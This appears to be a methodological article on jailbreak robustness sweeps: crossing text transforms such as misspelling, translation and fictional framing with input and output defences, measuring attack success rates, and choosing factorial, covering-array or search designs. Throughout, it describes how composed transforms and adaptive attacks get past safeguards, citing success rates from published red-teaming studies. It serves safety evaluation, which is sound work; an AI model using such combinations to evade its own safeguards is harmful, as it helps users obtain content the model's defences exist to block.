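# Robustness sweeps over text transforms and defences: design and statistical interpretation

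## What a robustness sweep is, with a small example

A robustness sweep is an experiment on a language model and its safeguards. The experimenter takes a fixed set of test requests, rewrites each one in several ways (for example, by adding misspellings or translating it), sends every version through every safeguard under study, and records each outcome. The result is a table of rates, usually with one row per kind of rewriting and one column per safeguard. Safety researchers mostly run sweeps on harmful requests, so a failure means the model helped with something it should have refused.

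The extra rows matter because results on clean text carry over poorly to messy text. *perturber* (2026), which describes a software service for altering test texts, cites a study by Romanou and colleagues in which a single alteration reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. That study measured ordinary task accuracy. The concern is greater for safety, because the person typing the request may be looking for wording that gets past the defences.

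### One request through one cell

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 100 harmful requests, uses a request for a phishing email as an example in its instructions. In a sweep, a base request like this is an *item*. Every cell of the table reuses the same items, so the cells are comparable.

A *transform* is a rule that rewrites an input text. Character noise is a simple case. For example, *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) swaps one letter with its neighbour, so "thanks" becomes "thakns". Other classes are translation, encoding, paraphrase and framing, which wraps the request in a role or a story. The *identity transform* leaves the text unchanged and serves as the control. A *composed transform* applies two or more rules in a stated order, so "translation followed by character noise" puts the misspellings into the translated text. The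 name of a class doesn't specify the exact rule. *perturber* fixes the definitions of 68 alterations because research teams keep writing their own versions, and small differences between versions make the published numbers hard to compare.

A transform is only part of an attack. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) splits an attack on a text model into four parts: a goal function that determines whether the attack worked, constraints on which edits are valid, a transformation that proposes edits, and a search method that queries the model and keeps the promising edits. The simplest sweep drops the search and applies the same rule to every item, regardless of how the model responded to the previous one.

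The rewritten request then meets a *defence*, a component that rewrites, screens or blocks a model's input or output to reduce harmful responses. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested defences at three points of the pipeline: guards that block a suspicious input, components that modify the input, and guards that screen the finished answer. A spelling normaliser modifies the input. It corrects the spelling of the phishing request, so the model sees something close to the original and has a fair chance of refusing it. The same operation can be a transform when the attacker applies it and a defence when the operator does. Paraphrase is one example, and the baseline defences of Chao and colleagues include synonym substitution and removing words that are not in a dictionary.

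The model answers, and a *judge* (a person, a rule or another model) labels the attack a success or a failure. The judge should compare the answer with the original item, not the transformed version. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as a success only if the answer both violates the safety policy and addresses the harmful request, so an offensive answer about something else does not count. Judges also make mistakes, and some transforms cause more of them than others.

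For an input defence the whole path fits in one line. Write *x*ᵢ for item *i*, *T* for the transform, *D* for the defence, *M* for the model and *J* for the judge. The recorded label is

$$Y_i = J\big(M(D(T(x_i))),\; x_i\big)$$

with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A defence that works on the output goes outside *M* instead of inside it. A *cell* is one combination of transform, defence and model, with all its recorded outcomes, and its *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of items on which the attack succeeds:

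$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i$$

This simple form assumes one response per item. If an attack can make several attempts per item, calculating the rate also requires a rule for counting them. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same fraction for a single harmful behaviour, as the share of test cases that elicit it from the model.

Suppose the misspelt phishing request gets a usable answer with no defence and a refusal with the normaliser. The item adds a 1 to the no-defence cell and a 0 to the normaliser cell. A sweep that keeps a label for each item preserves this pairing, which is lost if only the cell totals are kept.

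### From image corruptions to attack-by-defence grids

The design comes from image recognition. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions, such as blur, snow and pixelation, to one set of test images at five severities each. They reported each classifier's results by corruption next to its error on clean images. In 2020 two toolkits did similar work for text. Morris and colleagues put 16 published attacks into one framework, and Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList arranged tests in a matrix of language capabilities by test types. One of those types, the invariance test, changes the input in a way that should leave the answer the same, and a sweep over harmful requests uses the same logic. Benchmarks in 2024 added the harmful requests. Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attack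 methods on 33 models and defences, and Chao and colleagues paired every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic to check how often a defended model refuses harmless ones. Large grids of attacks and defences followed. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *AISafetyLab*, crossed 13 attacks with 16 defences; *PandaGuard* (2025) implements 19 attacks and 12 defences and covers 49 models; Chen and colleagues collected 19 attacks, 29 defences and 19 judges; and Luo and Han used 19 attacks and 15 defences. Some of these grids were tested on older models. Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both ran their attack-by-defence tables on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. Luo and Han ran the corresponding stage on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, though they also report that the defences work on two recent models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) cautions that some of its attacks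 are several years old and that the models they first succeeded on may have been easier targets.

### Three questions for one table

People use sweeps to answer three different questions: where the system fails, which transform causes the failure, and which defence to deploy. Each question requires different evidence from the results table, even though the table looks the same for all three.

An average over the whole table can hide the cells where a system fails. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks against 10 models with one judge. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most robust, with a mean attack success rate of 9.13% and no successes for 15 of the attacks. Yet one attack succeeded 82% of the time and another 51.1%. Those two rates are far more useful for fixing the model than the mean. Ribeiro and colleagues made the same criticism of accuracy scores in 2020,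 arguing that a single aggregate makes it hard to see where a model goes wrong.

To measure a transform's effect, a sweep needs an identity row, which gives the results for unchanged requests. If 40 of 200 misspelt requests succeed, misspelling accounts only for the excess over the number that succeed unchanged. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) includes such a row for a guard model, a classifier that flags harmful text. On clean requests, the guard missed 4.1% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the harmless ones; with random capitalisation, it missed 13.6% and wrongly flagged 19.3%.

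The same table shows why every row should use the same items. Its F1 score for harmful text, which combines misses and false alarms into one number, rises from 0.889 on clean requests to 0.955 on lower-cased ones, even though both error rates are slightly worse on the lower-cased text. This could not happen if the two rows used identical items. Most likely, the rows contain different shares of harmful text. If so, part of any gap between them may come from the items rather than the transform.

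Some designers choose transforms according to what they want to diagnose. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, includes a transform only if it corresponds to an interpretable capability, such as recognising a risk across languages or recovering hidden text. A high rate in one of its 21 rows therefore suggests what may have gone wrong.

Choosing a defence is the most demanding use of a sweep table, because a defence that blocks attacks can also make the model less useful. In the grid of Zhang and colleagues, a defence labelled Robust Aligned cut the average attack success rate from 61.2% to 11.8%, but it also raised refusals on a set of harmless test prompts from 5.2% to 93.2%, which few operators would accept. Attackers also adapt to defences, and a transform fixed in advance is not an *adaptive attack*, meaning one designed or tuned against the particular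 defence. Chao and colleagues point out that attacks carried over from undefended models give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. A defence can therefore do well in every row of a sweep and still fail against an adaptive attack.

### The invented grid

The counts below are invented. They cover one model and 200 harmful items, with one response per item in each of 12 cells, for a total of 2,400 labels. The spelling normaliser restores standard spelling before the request reaches the model. The paraphraser rewords the whole request. The last row shows how many of a separate set of 200 benign requests the system refused.

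| Invented data | No defence | Spelling normaliser | Paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 10 (5%) | 10 (5%) | 20 (10%) |
| Character noise | 40 (20%) | 10 (5%) | 28 (14%) |
| Translation | 30 (15%) | 28 (14%) | 28 (14%) |
| Translation followed by character noise | 80 (40%) | 52 (26%) | 30 (15%) |
| *Refusals on 200 benign requests* | 4 (2%) | 6 (3%) | 16 (8%) |

The first four rows count successes for the attack, so lower is better for the defender. The normaliser repairs spelling and, as expected, brings character noise back down to 10 successes, the level of unchanged text. The top right cell is more surprising, because unchanged requests succeed twice as often with the paraphraser as with no defence. A defence can have this effect if, for instance, rewording softens a blunt request that the model would otherwise have refused.

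A reader will probably draw three conclusions from the table alone. Later sections test each one using the same counts.

One reading is that the normaliser is the better defence. It lets through 100 of 800 attempts (12.5%) across the four harmful rows, compared with 106 (13.25%) for the paraphraser and 160 (20%) for the undefended model. It also refuses only 6 benign requests, while the paraphraser refuses 16. But its lead on harmful requests is only six successes, and in the composed row it does worse, letting through 52 attempts to the paraphraser's 30. Which defence is better therefore depends on whether the operator cares about the average or the worst case.

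Noise and translation also appear to reinforce each other, if we assume that their separate effects should add. Without a defence, noise adds 30 successes to the baseline of 10 and translation adds 20, so under that assumption the composed transform would score 60. It actually scores 80, which is 20 more than the sum predicts.

The remaining conclusion is that translation defeats both defences, since the normaliser and the paraphraser each reduce successes only from 30 to 28. Published results can look similar. In the grid of Zhang and colleagues, a translation attack succeeded on 18 of 50 requests (36%) without a defence and on 15 (30%) with paraphrasing. But Prompt Guard, their classifier on input queries, stopped the translated requests completely, so a result about two defences is weak evidence about defences in general. The translation row may also reflect errors by the judge. *Concerns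 in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks in low-resource languages scored 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under a model judge. If the judge behind the invented grid were a keyword matcher, many of the 28 successes under each defence could be useless answers.

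## Choosing the cells: controls, full grids and reduced designs

The invented grid has 12 cells, few enough to run them all. With more transforms, the number of cells grows quickly, and the designer has to decide which to leave out. The controls should stay in, because the other cells are hard to interpret without them.

### Controls

The row of unchanged text is the baseline for every transform, but a high success rate there can mean there is a problem with the items. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study. That study had reported that the unaltered prompts succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 and 52% on Vicuna, both models from 2023, and 80% or more in some categories. Many of the prompts were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A transform can't raise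 the success rate much on such prompts, because the model has no reason to refuse them in the first place.

The no-defence column separates the defence's effect from the model's own refusals. In the invented grid, the spelling normaliser lets through only 10 unchanged requests, but the undefended model also lets through 10, so the low count can't be credited to the normaliser.

Benign requests need to go through every transform and every defence. The invented grid has only one benign figure per defence, which is too few. A filter that rejected all misspelt text would get a perfect score in the character-noise row, and benign requests with normal spelling would never reveal the problem. The guard model in the previous section had a milder form of this fault, with many false alarms under random capitalisation. Benign rows also show which transforms the model can't read. If it can't answer a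 harmless question in some encoding, a low attack success rate in that encoding is weak evidence of safety.

The last control is plain resampling: sending the unchanged request as many times as the attack gets to try. Most deployed models sample their answers, so a request that meets a refusal once may get an answer the next time. Suppose a sweep counts an item as broken if any of 12 transforms succeeds. The fair comparison is 12 attempts with the unchanged text, which succeeded on 5% of items in a single attempt. If every item had the same 5% chance each time, the share that succeeds at least once would be

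$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

or 46%, with no transform at all. If instead 10 of the 200 items always succeed and the rest never do, the share stays at 5%. One response per item can't distinguish these two cases, so the designer has to run the extra samples. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend this baseline for any attack that counts the best of several attempts, having found that it came close to the best published attack on one older model.

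A composed transform also needs each of its components as a separate row. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) did this for models that answer questions about images. It tested a degraded image with the original question, the original image with a misspelt question, and then the degraded image with the misspelt question, using the same image file and question text each time. A text sweep that combines translation with misspellings can do the same by saving the translation and adding the misspellings to that copy. A fresh translation might differ from the first, and that difference would be mixed up with the effect of the misspellings.

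### Crossing, seeds and run order

A design is *crossed* when every item goes through every cell, as in the invented grid. The simplest way to do this is to generate each transformed text once, with a fixed random seed, and send the saved text to every defence.

A transform can leave some inputs unchanged, so its output is worth checking. Wan and Wang planned 661,500 inputs per model and found that only 384,069 were distinct, partly because a random edit sometimes selected no word in a short question. If a sweep includes many unchanged inputs, the transform will look weaker than it is.

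A fixed seed ties the result to one set of misspellings, so a second seed helps show how much the result depends on which letters changed. Fixing the seed also doesn't guarantee the same response twice. Wan and Wang had their models always choose the most likely next word, then reran every recorded failure on combined changes for two of the models. About 90% failed again, and fewer than 1% of a matched set of passes turned into failures.

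Run order matters because models change. If a team runs the no-defence column on Monday and the normaliser column on Friday, and the provider updates the model on Wednesday, the team can't separate the effect of the update from the effect of the normaliser. Sending all the requests in random order spreads the update across both columns. It also helps to log the model version, date, system prompt, temperature, length limit, defence version and judge version with each response. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many faulty comparisons were impossible to repair afterwards without very detailed logs, so they had to run new experiments for their own paper.

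### What the full sweep costs

A sweep might apply 12 transforms singly, in pairs and in threes, without repeating a transform within a request. Different orders count as different conditions. The sweep might also have six defences, including "no defence", and 200 items.

| Transforms applied | Conditions | Responses (× 6 defences × 200 items) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,200 |
| One | 12 | 14,400 |
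| Two, in order | 12 × 11 = 132 | 158,400 |
| Three, in order | 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 | 1,584,000 |
| Total | 1,465 | 1,758,000 |

This count assumes one model and one response per item, and the judge has to label every response. A benign set of the same size doubles the total to 3,516,000. Assuming one cent per response, including the judge, the harmful set alone would cost $17,580.

Triples account for 90% of the responses, mostly because each order counts as a separate condition. Ignoring order leaves 66 pairs and 220 triples, for a total of 299 conditions and 358,800 responses. This large reduction assumes that order makes little difference, which a designer would need to test on some pairs first.

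### Full and fractional factorials

Each thing the experimenter varies is a *factor*, and its settings are *levels*. A *full factorial* runs every combination of levels. For example, the harmful part of the invented grid has noise on or off, translation on or off, and three defence settings, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 cells. A full factorial can answer the widest range of questions, including what average effect each factor has, how the effects change in combination, and which cell in the grid is worst. But the number of cells multiplies with every added factor. Twelve transforms that can each be on or off, applied in a fixed order, give 4,096 combinations before any defences are included.

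A *fractional factorial* runs a balanced subset of these combinations, but the chosen runs can't separate certain effects from each other, a problem called *aliasing*. The table below illustrates this with four of the eight possible combinations of noise, translation and framing, with + for on and − for off. The fifth column multiplies the signs for noise and translation, and represents the interaction between them. The counts come from the no-defence column of the invented grid, on the assumption that framing has no effect.

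| Run | Noise | Translation | Framing | Noise × translation | Successes out of 200 (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | − | − | − | 40 |
| 2 | − | + | − | − | 30 |
| 3 | − | − | + | + | 10 |
| 4 | + | + | + | + | 80 |

The usual estimate of a factor's effect is the average of the runs where it is on minus the average of the runs where it is off. For framing, this is

$$\frac{10 + 80}{2} - \frac{40 + 30}{2} = 10$$

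Framing appears to add 10 successes, although we assumed it has no effect. The 10 extra successes come from noise and translation reinforcing each other. The columns for framing and for noise × translation are identical, so no analysis of these four runs can distinguish the two explanations, however many items each run includes. The experimenter needs a different run, such as noise and translation without framing.

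These four runs also leave out the unchanged text. The other four combinations, which apply either no transforms or exactly two, include it, so they are the better half for a sweep, though they have the same aliasing problem.

With a larger fraction of the grid, effects can be aliased with higher-order interactions instead. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to the training of small language models using 16 of the 32 combinations. The effect of each single change is aliased with a four-way interaction, and each two-way interaction with a three-way one. The two-way estimates can therefore be interpreted only if the three-way interactions are small. Sengupta ran each of the 16 combinations with a second seed, and notes that repetition measures the noise but does not remove the aliasing. An estimate near zero can also result from two large aliased effects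 that cancel.

A fractional factorial works well for finding which transforms matter on average, but poorly for finding the worst cell, which may not be among the runs. It also relies on the assumption that complicated interactions are small. That assumption is riskier for attacks than for many other subjects, because people often combine transforms in the hope of an effect that the individual transforms don't have.

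### Covering arrays

Software testers often have a simpler goal, which is to make sure that they have tried every small combination at least once. A *t-way covering array* is a set of runs in which, for any *t* factors, every combination of their levels appears somewhere. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give an example with ten on/off factors. Thirteen tests cover every three-way combination, compared with 1,024 tests for the full factorial. The number of tests grows in proportion to

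$$v^{t} \log n$$

for *n* factors with *v* levels each. Adding another transform is therefore cheap, while raising *t* is expensive.

The method relies on the observation that most software failures involve only a few factors. In one NASA application that Kuhn and colleagues describe, 67% of the failures were triggered by a single value, 93% by combinations of up to two values, and 98% by combinations of up to three. These percentages may not hold for language models.

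The four runs in the aliasing table also form a two-way covering array. Every on/off combination of any two transforms appears exactly once. If noise and translation together break the model, run 4 will probably show the failure, but not whether framing was also needed to cause it.

Most covering arrays aren't balanced. Kuhn and colleagues cover all pairs of settings for 72 computer platforms in 10 tests. In their table, three of the four tests on OS X use Firefox, compared with one of the three on Windows XP, so a difference between the two operating systems could partly reflect the browser. This imbalance does no harm when looking for bugs, but it makes the array a bad basis for estimating effects. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, similarly distinguishes covering combinations from predicting how their interactions change a model's behaviour.

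So a covering array can only be used to check whether any small combination causes a failure, and that check is approximate. Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing all pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. Because a failure can depend on more than *t* factors, *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) describes covering arrays as a supplement to other methods, such as random testing. A language model that samples its answers may also refuse by chance the one time the dangerous combination is tested.

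If the money might run out before all the tests have run, their order matters too. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) defines covering arrays and also *combinatorial test sequences*, which order the tests for this situation. The order of the transforms within a request is a separate matter, which an ordinary covering array ignores. Kuhn and colleagues devote a separate chapter to *sequence-covering arrays*, which cover different orders of events.

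### Capping the number of transforms

Standard fractional designs turn each transform on in half of the runs, which is a problem when there are many transforms. With 12, the average request gets six at once. Text that has been through six transforms may well be unreadable, and we learn little from it about attacks that anyone would use.

Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, study designs in which every run has exactly *k* of the *p* factors active. They had a related problem in mind: building prompts from reusable components, where too many components make the prompt long and the model's reasoning worse. The usual fractional factorials don't fit under such a cap. Instead, Xie and colleagues look for sets of runs in which each factor appears about equally often and so does each pair. With *n* runs, the average number of appearances is

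$$\bar r = \frac{nk}{p} \text{ per factor}, \qquad \bar\lambda = \frac{nk(k-1)}{p(p-1)} \text{ per pair}$$

Their worked example has six factors, three active at a time, and seven runs. On average, each factor appears in 3.5 runs and each pair in 1.4. Actual counts must be whole numbers, so the best available design uses each factor three or four times and each pair once or twice.

For the 12 transforms in the cost calculation, 44 triples would include each transform 11 times and each pair twice. With six defences and 200 items, the design needs 52,800 responses, compared with 1,584,000 for all ordered triples. The designer would still have to fix the order within each triple or draw it at random.

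Under the cap, every run contains exactly three transforms, so no comparison between runs shows the effect of adding a transform to plain text. The runs can show whether noise contributes more than framing, but not how much either adds to an unchanged request. Including the unchanged text and the 12 single transforms solves this and brings the total to 57 conditions, or 68,400 responses. The resulting design works well for finding which transforms contribute most to combinations of a realistic size. It can't estimate every pairwise interaction within the triples, since there are 66 pairs and only 44 triples.

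### What reduced suites miss

Finding out what a smaller set of tests misses requires running the full set as well. Wan and Wang did this with four open models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters and 1,500 questions about images. They applied five types of image change and five types of text change, each at four strengths, which gives 400 combinations per question. Including the unaltered input and the 40 single changes, they collected about 2.6 million responses.

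The results are clearest for two Qwen models. Of the questions that each model answered correctly in the original form and under all 40 single changes, Qwen2.5-VL failed 29% under at least one combination of changes, and Qwen3-VL failed 26%. Fewer than 0.6% of the individual responses to combinations were failures, but they were spread over many questions, so an average over responses doesn't show how many questions were affected.

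Testing the strongest combinations first was only partly effective as a shortcut. Of the questions that also passed all 25 maximum-strength combinations, 14% and 11% still failed elsewhere in the grid. One reason is that each strength used its own random edits, so the strongest version of a misspelt question wasn't made by adding edits to the weaker ones. A text sweep with random misspellings at several strengths would have the same property.

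Wan and Wang also compared ways of choosing 25 combinations per question. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions that each one found.

| Choice of 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64 arrays) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other three models | 80% | 80% |

Even the best of the 64 covering arrays did worse than testing the strongest combinations first. The learned order did best, but it relied on full grids already run on three other models. It best suits a team that tests successive model versions and keeps its old results.

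These were ordinary questions about images, with no harmful requests and no defences, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a jailbreak sweep. But there too, passing each transform on its own is probably weak evidence about combinations.

### Guided search

The learned order was fixed before the new model was tested, whereas a guided search uses the results so far to choose the next cell.

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tested this approach unusually well in *TESTNAV*, because they also ran the full grid. They used four types of perturbation at six levels each, counting "off" as a level, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 configurations. The benchmarks covered image classification, paraphrase detection and code generation. The models were old, including RoBERTa-base and CodeGen-2B.

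TESTNAV tries to make the model's performance drop as much as possible while keeping the altered input close to the original, since a failure on garbled input is uninteresting. These two objectives conflict, so there is no single best configuration. TESTNAV instead looks for the *Pareto front*, the set of configurations that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on the other. The search starts with a random batch, keeps the configurations with the best trade-offs, combines and alters them to produce new candidates, and repeats.

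TESTNAV had to evaluate between 35.8% and 89.3% of the space to recover the entire front, depending on the benchmark and similarity measure. It was up to 2.15 times faster than the other searches that recovered everything. On text and code, however, a simpler greedy or genetic search found the front sooner on average in five of six comparisons. Arif and colleagues tuned TESTNAV's settings on the same four benchmarks, so it would probably do somewhat worse on others. The saving looks modest for anyone who needs every good trade-off, but finding a few bad failures should take far fewer evaluations.

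In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) used search algorithms to select single and combined text perturbations for testing Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, two models from 2024. They aimed for a high success rate and a low token cost. They multiplied the success rate by a similarity score, so perturbations that heavily damage the text score low. In their example, a perturbation with a 33% success rate and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29, while one with a 68% success rate and a similarity of 0.11 scores 0.07. The best of their four algorithms also had the highest running cost.

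Search is the right tool for finding severe failures on a limited budget, but it can't provide the grid's average. In the no-defence column of the invented grid, the four rows average 20%. Suppose a search tries character noise and gets 20%, then tries the misspellings on translated text, gets 40%, and stops. The cells it visited average 30%. Both measurements are correct, but their average is too high because the search chose the second cell after the first looked promising.

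With a random sample of cells, the designer sets each cell's chance of selection before seeing any results, so the sample average is a fair estimate of the grid average. In a search, a cell's chance of being run depends on earlier results and is usually unknown. A more aggressive search would produce a higher average for the same model. Comparing defences this way is even worse, because the search runs different cells for each defence, so the averages cover different sets of transforms. A designer who wants both the worst cases and an average should draw a separate random sample for the average and report the searched cells on their own.

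## Composed transforms: order, persistence and preserved meaning

Each combination of transforms in a sweep needs checking, because it may not do what its name suggests. The second transform works on the output of the first, so it may erase the first one's changes or garble the text so badly that no model could answer it.

### Order

If $T_1$ comes first and $T_2$ second, the composed transform is

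$$(T_2 \circ T_1)(x) = T_2(T_1(x))$$

This is the usual notation in mathematics, and it reads from right to left, but not all papers on jailbreaks follow it. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) write $M_1 \circ M_2$ for the chain that applies $M_1$ first, while Luo and Han use an arrow that reads from left to right. Spelling out the order in words, as in "translation followed by character noise", avoids confusion.

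Order can matter even for trivial edits. *perturber* applies one alteration per call, and users chain the calls themselves. Capitalising each word and then merging the two words turns "hello world" into "HelloWorld". The reverse order gives "Helloworld", because merging leaves only one word to capitalise.

When translation and character noise are combined, their order determines whether the final text contains any noise. The table starts from the sentence "Please return the red book to the library."

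| Order | After the first step | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, then translation | Plesae return the red boko to the lirbary. | Veuillez rapporter le livre rouge à la bibliothèque. |
| Translation, then noise | Veuillez rapporter le livre rouge à la bibliothèque. | Veuillez rapporter le lirve rogue à la bibliohtèque. |

A good translator reads through the misspellings and writes correct French, so noise added first mostly disappears. Noise added afterwards stays.

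How much of the noise disappears in translation depends on the translator. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, swapped adjacent letters in English sentences, had several systems translate them into French, and measured the loss in COMET, an automatic score of translation quality. On clean text, GPT-3.5 scored about 89 and OPUS, a small dedicated translation model, about 88. They estimate that a swap in every word would lower OPUS's score by 71 points and GPT-3.5's by between 4 and 5. The language pair also matters, since GPT-3.5 would lose about 21 points when translating from Korean into English. All the systems they tested are now old. In tests of 18 open models, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, found that typos harmed translation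 from English less than translation into English. Most jailbreak test sets are in English, so noise followed by translation usually runs in the more robust direction, and the result in the composed cell will often be close to that for translation alone.

Some pairs of transforms produce the same text in either order, such as doubling the spaces and capitalising every letter. For transforms that follow a fixed rule, a designer can apply both orders to every item and compare the outputs before sending anything to a model. If the outputs match for every item, one of the two cells is redundant.

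### A defence in the chain

A defence that rewrites the input is one more function in the chain:

$$M\big(D(T_2(T_1(x)))\big)$$

A defence can undo the transform applied before it, leave it in place or make it more effective. In the invented grid, the spelling normaliser undoes character noise, while the paraphraser leaves translation almost untouched. No defence in the grid makes a transform more effective, though the paraphraser makes requests with no transform more effective.

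The order of the transforms affects how much the defence has to correct. If noise comes before translation, the normaliser probably receives clean text in another language, with no misspellings to fix. If noise comes last, it has to correct misspellings in that language. In the grid, the normaliser cuts successes in the composed row from 80 to 52. That is still well above the 28 for translation alone, which would fit a normaliser that recognises only some of the foreign misspellings.

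Correcting text can also introduce errors. Peters and Martins found that correcting the source text before translation reduced the damage from artificial misspellings and did little harm to clean text, though stronger translation models gained much less. Correction worked less well on social media posts, probably because they contained too few errors for the fixes to outweigh the new errors it introduced.

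When a defence seems to make a real attack stronger, the difference may just be variation between runs. Luo and Han tested an attack that uses a language model to rewrite the request. It succeeded on 91 of 100 requests against undefended Vicuna, and on 97 when a defence placed examples of refusals in the prompt. But it also succeeded on 94 behind a filter that blocks strange-looking text and passes everything else unchanged. Such a filter can't help an attacker, so those three extra successes must come from running the attack again. The six extra successes with the refusal examples are not much more than that.

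### Checking persistence

The simplest check on a composed cell is whether both transforms are still present in the final text. For many rule-based transforms, a basic detector is enough: a language identifier for translation, a dictionary lookup for misspellings, or a decoding attempt for an encoding. All of these detectors can miss cases. In the French sentence above, swapping two letters of *rouge* (red) produces *rogue*, a French word for "haughty", so a dictionary lookup would find only two of the three misspellings. Detecting framing or paraphrase requires a classifier or a human reader, and a classifier needs testing on texts that people have labelled.

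The detector is worth running twice, after the last transform and after the defence. If the noise is already gone before the defence is applied, the composed text is just a translated text. If the noise disappears only after the defence, the defence removed it, which is a finding about the defence.

### Checking meaning

The text also has to preserve the original item's request. Translated text can be checked by back-translation, which is translating the final text into the original language and comparing it with the item. The back-translator can add its own drift. According to *perturber*, which offers round-trip translation as a way to paraphrase text, a more distant language causes more drift. A good back-translator also repairs misspellings, so a high similarity score shows that a capable reader could recover the meaning, but the target model may be less capable.

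Fluent output can be inaccurate. As the French source text became more misspelt, two of the systems that Peters and Martins tested kept producing fluent English while their translations got worse. They scored each translation against the clean source sentence, and a sweep should likewise score each output against the original, untransformed item.

Embedding similarity and edit distance take less computation than a judge model. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the angle between two lists measures how alike the texts are. *perturber* compared this score with the verdicts of Llama-3.3-70B, which judged whether pairs of texts meant the same. The rank correlation was 0.57, so embedding similarity can only partly replace a judge. Edit distance, which counts changed characters, correlated with the verdicts at −0.37. It measures meaning poorly, but it helps in interpreting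 the verdicts, because a judge will easily call two nearly identical texts the same.

The judge also needs checking. *perturber* includes alterations that change the content on purpose, and the judge gave these an average same-meaning rate of 0.15, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary ones. The gap suggests that the judge can detect changes in meaning, but all these figures come from only six input texts.

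Framing is awkward to score because the judge tended to treat a request with an added persona or emotional opening as a different message, which is reasonable but unhelpful here. For a framed item, the judge should be asked whether the text still makes the same request as the original item, regardless of what surrounds it.

### Checking comprehension

A composed transform can preserve a request's meaning for a human reader but leave the model unable to interpret it. As with single transforms, the designer can check for this by using benign questions with known answers and comparing the model's accuracy on the transformed and plain versions.

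A low success rate can be misleading if the model often fails to understand the transformed text. Suppose a composed transform succeeds on 10 of 200 harmful requests, or 5%. The model answers all 200 benign questions correctly in plain text, but only 60 under the same transform. If it understands harmful requests equally often, it understood about 60 of those too, and the success rate among them is 10 out of 60, or 17%. A later model that reads the text better might comply more often, even with the same safety training. This calculation is rough, since the harmful requests may be easier or harder to read than the benign questions.

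The choice of benign questions affects how well a model appears to understand transformed text. When Zhao and colleagues added seven typos for every ten words, their heaviest setting, the accuracy of Qwen models on mathematical word problems fell from about 40% to 27%. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, even the OLMo models, which learned mainly from English text, lost less than 10 points. Testing comprehension with only the second kind of task would suggest that a model reads noisy text quite well. Most harmful requests ask for a long, specific answer, so the benign questions should too. They should also contain the same kind of noise as the harmful requests, because the models coped better with typos imitating real keyboard slips than with random ones.

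The checks change what a low success rate means:

| Both transforms present | Meaning kept | Benign accuracy | Likely reading of a low success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | High | The model or defence resists this composed transform |
| No | Yes | High | The cell tests one transform, or none |
| Yes | No | Any | The text no longer makes the original request |
| Yes | Yes | Low | The model may not understand the request |

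These readings apply to individual items as well as to a whole cell. A composed transform may work as intended on short requests and fail on long ones, so it helps to save the results of the persistence and meaning checks with each label.

### Every ordered pair of twelve transforms

Bugnot and colleagues tested how often two simple transforms work better together than separately. Their 12 transforms include translation, symbol noise, encoding, paraphrase, fictional framing, role-play and misleading claims about what is ethical. They applied all 132 ordered pairs to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, an older benchmark, using a language model to perform each transform.

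The targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model. The first two were well out of date when the paper appeared in May 2026. Bugnot and colleagues chose models that weak attacks could sometimes get past, because testing a model that blocks everything can't reveal whether two transforms work better together. The choice is sensible for studying combinations, but the rates are weak evidence about current models.

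Most of the transforms did badly alone. The average success rate was 14.8% on GPT-3.5, 11.9% on DeepSeek and 7.0% on GPT-4. The exception was fictional framing, which succeeded 69.9%, 63.1% and 46.6% of the time, respectively.

A chain had to pass two tests to count as successful. *Completeness* requires both transforms to be recognisable in the final prompt, according to a set of language-model classifiers. *Validity* requires the chain to have a higher attack success rate than either transform alone:

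$$\mathrm{ASR}(M_1 \text{ then } M_2) > \max\{\mathrm{ASR}(M_1),\ \mathrm{ASR}(M_2)\}$$

An individual attack succeeded if one classifier labelled the response unsafe and another found that it fulfilled the original request.

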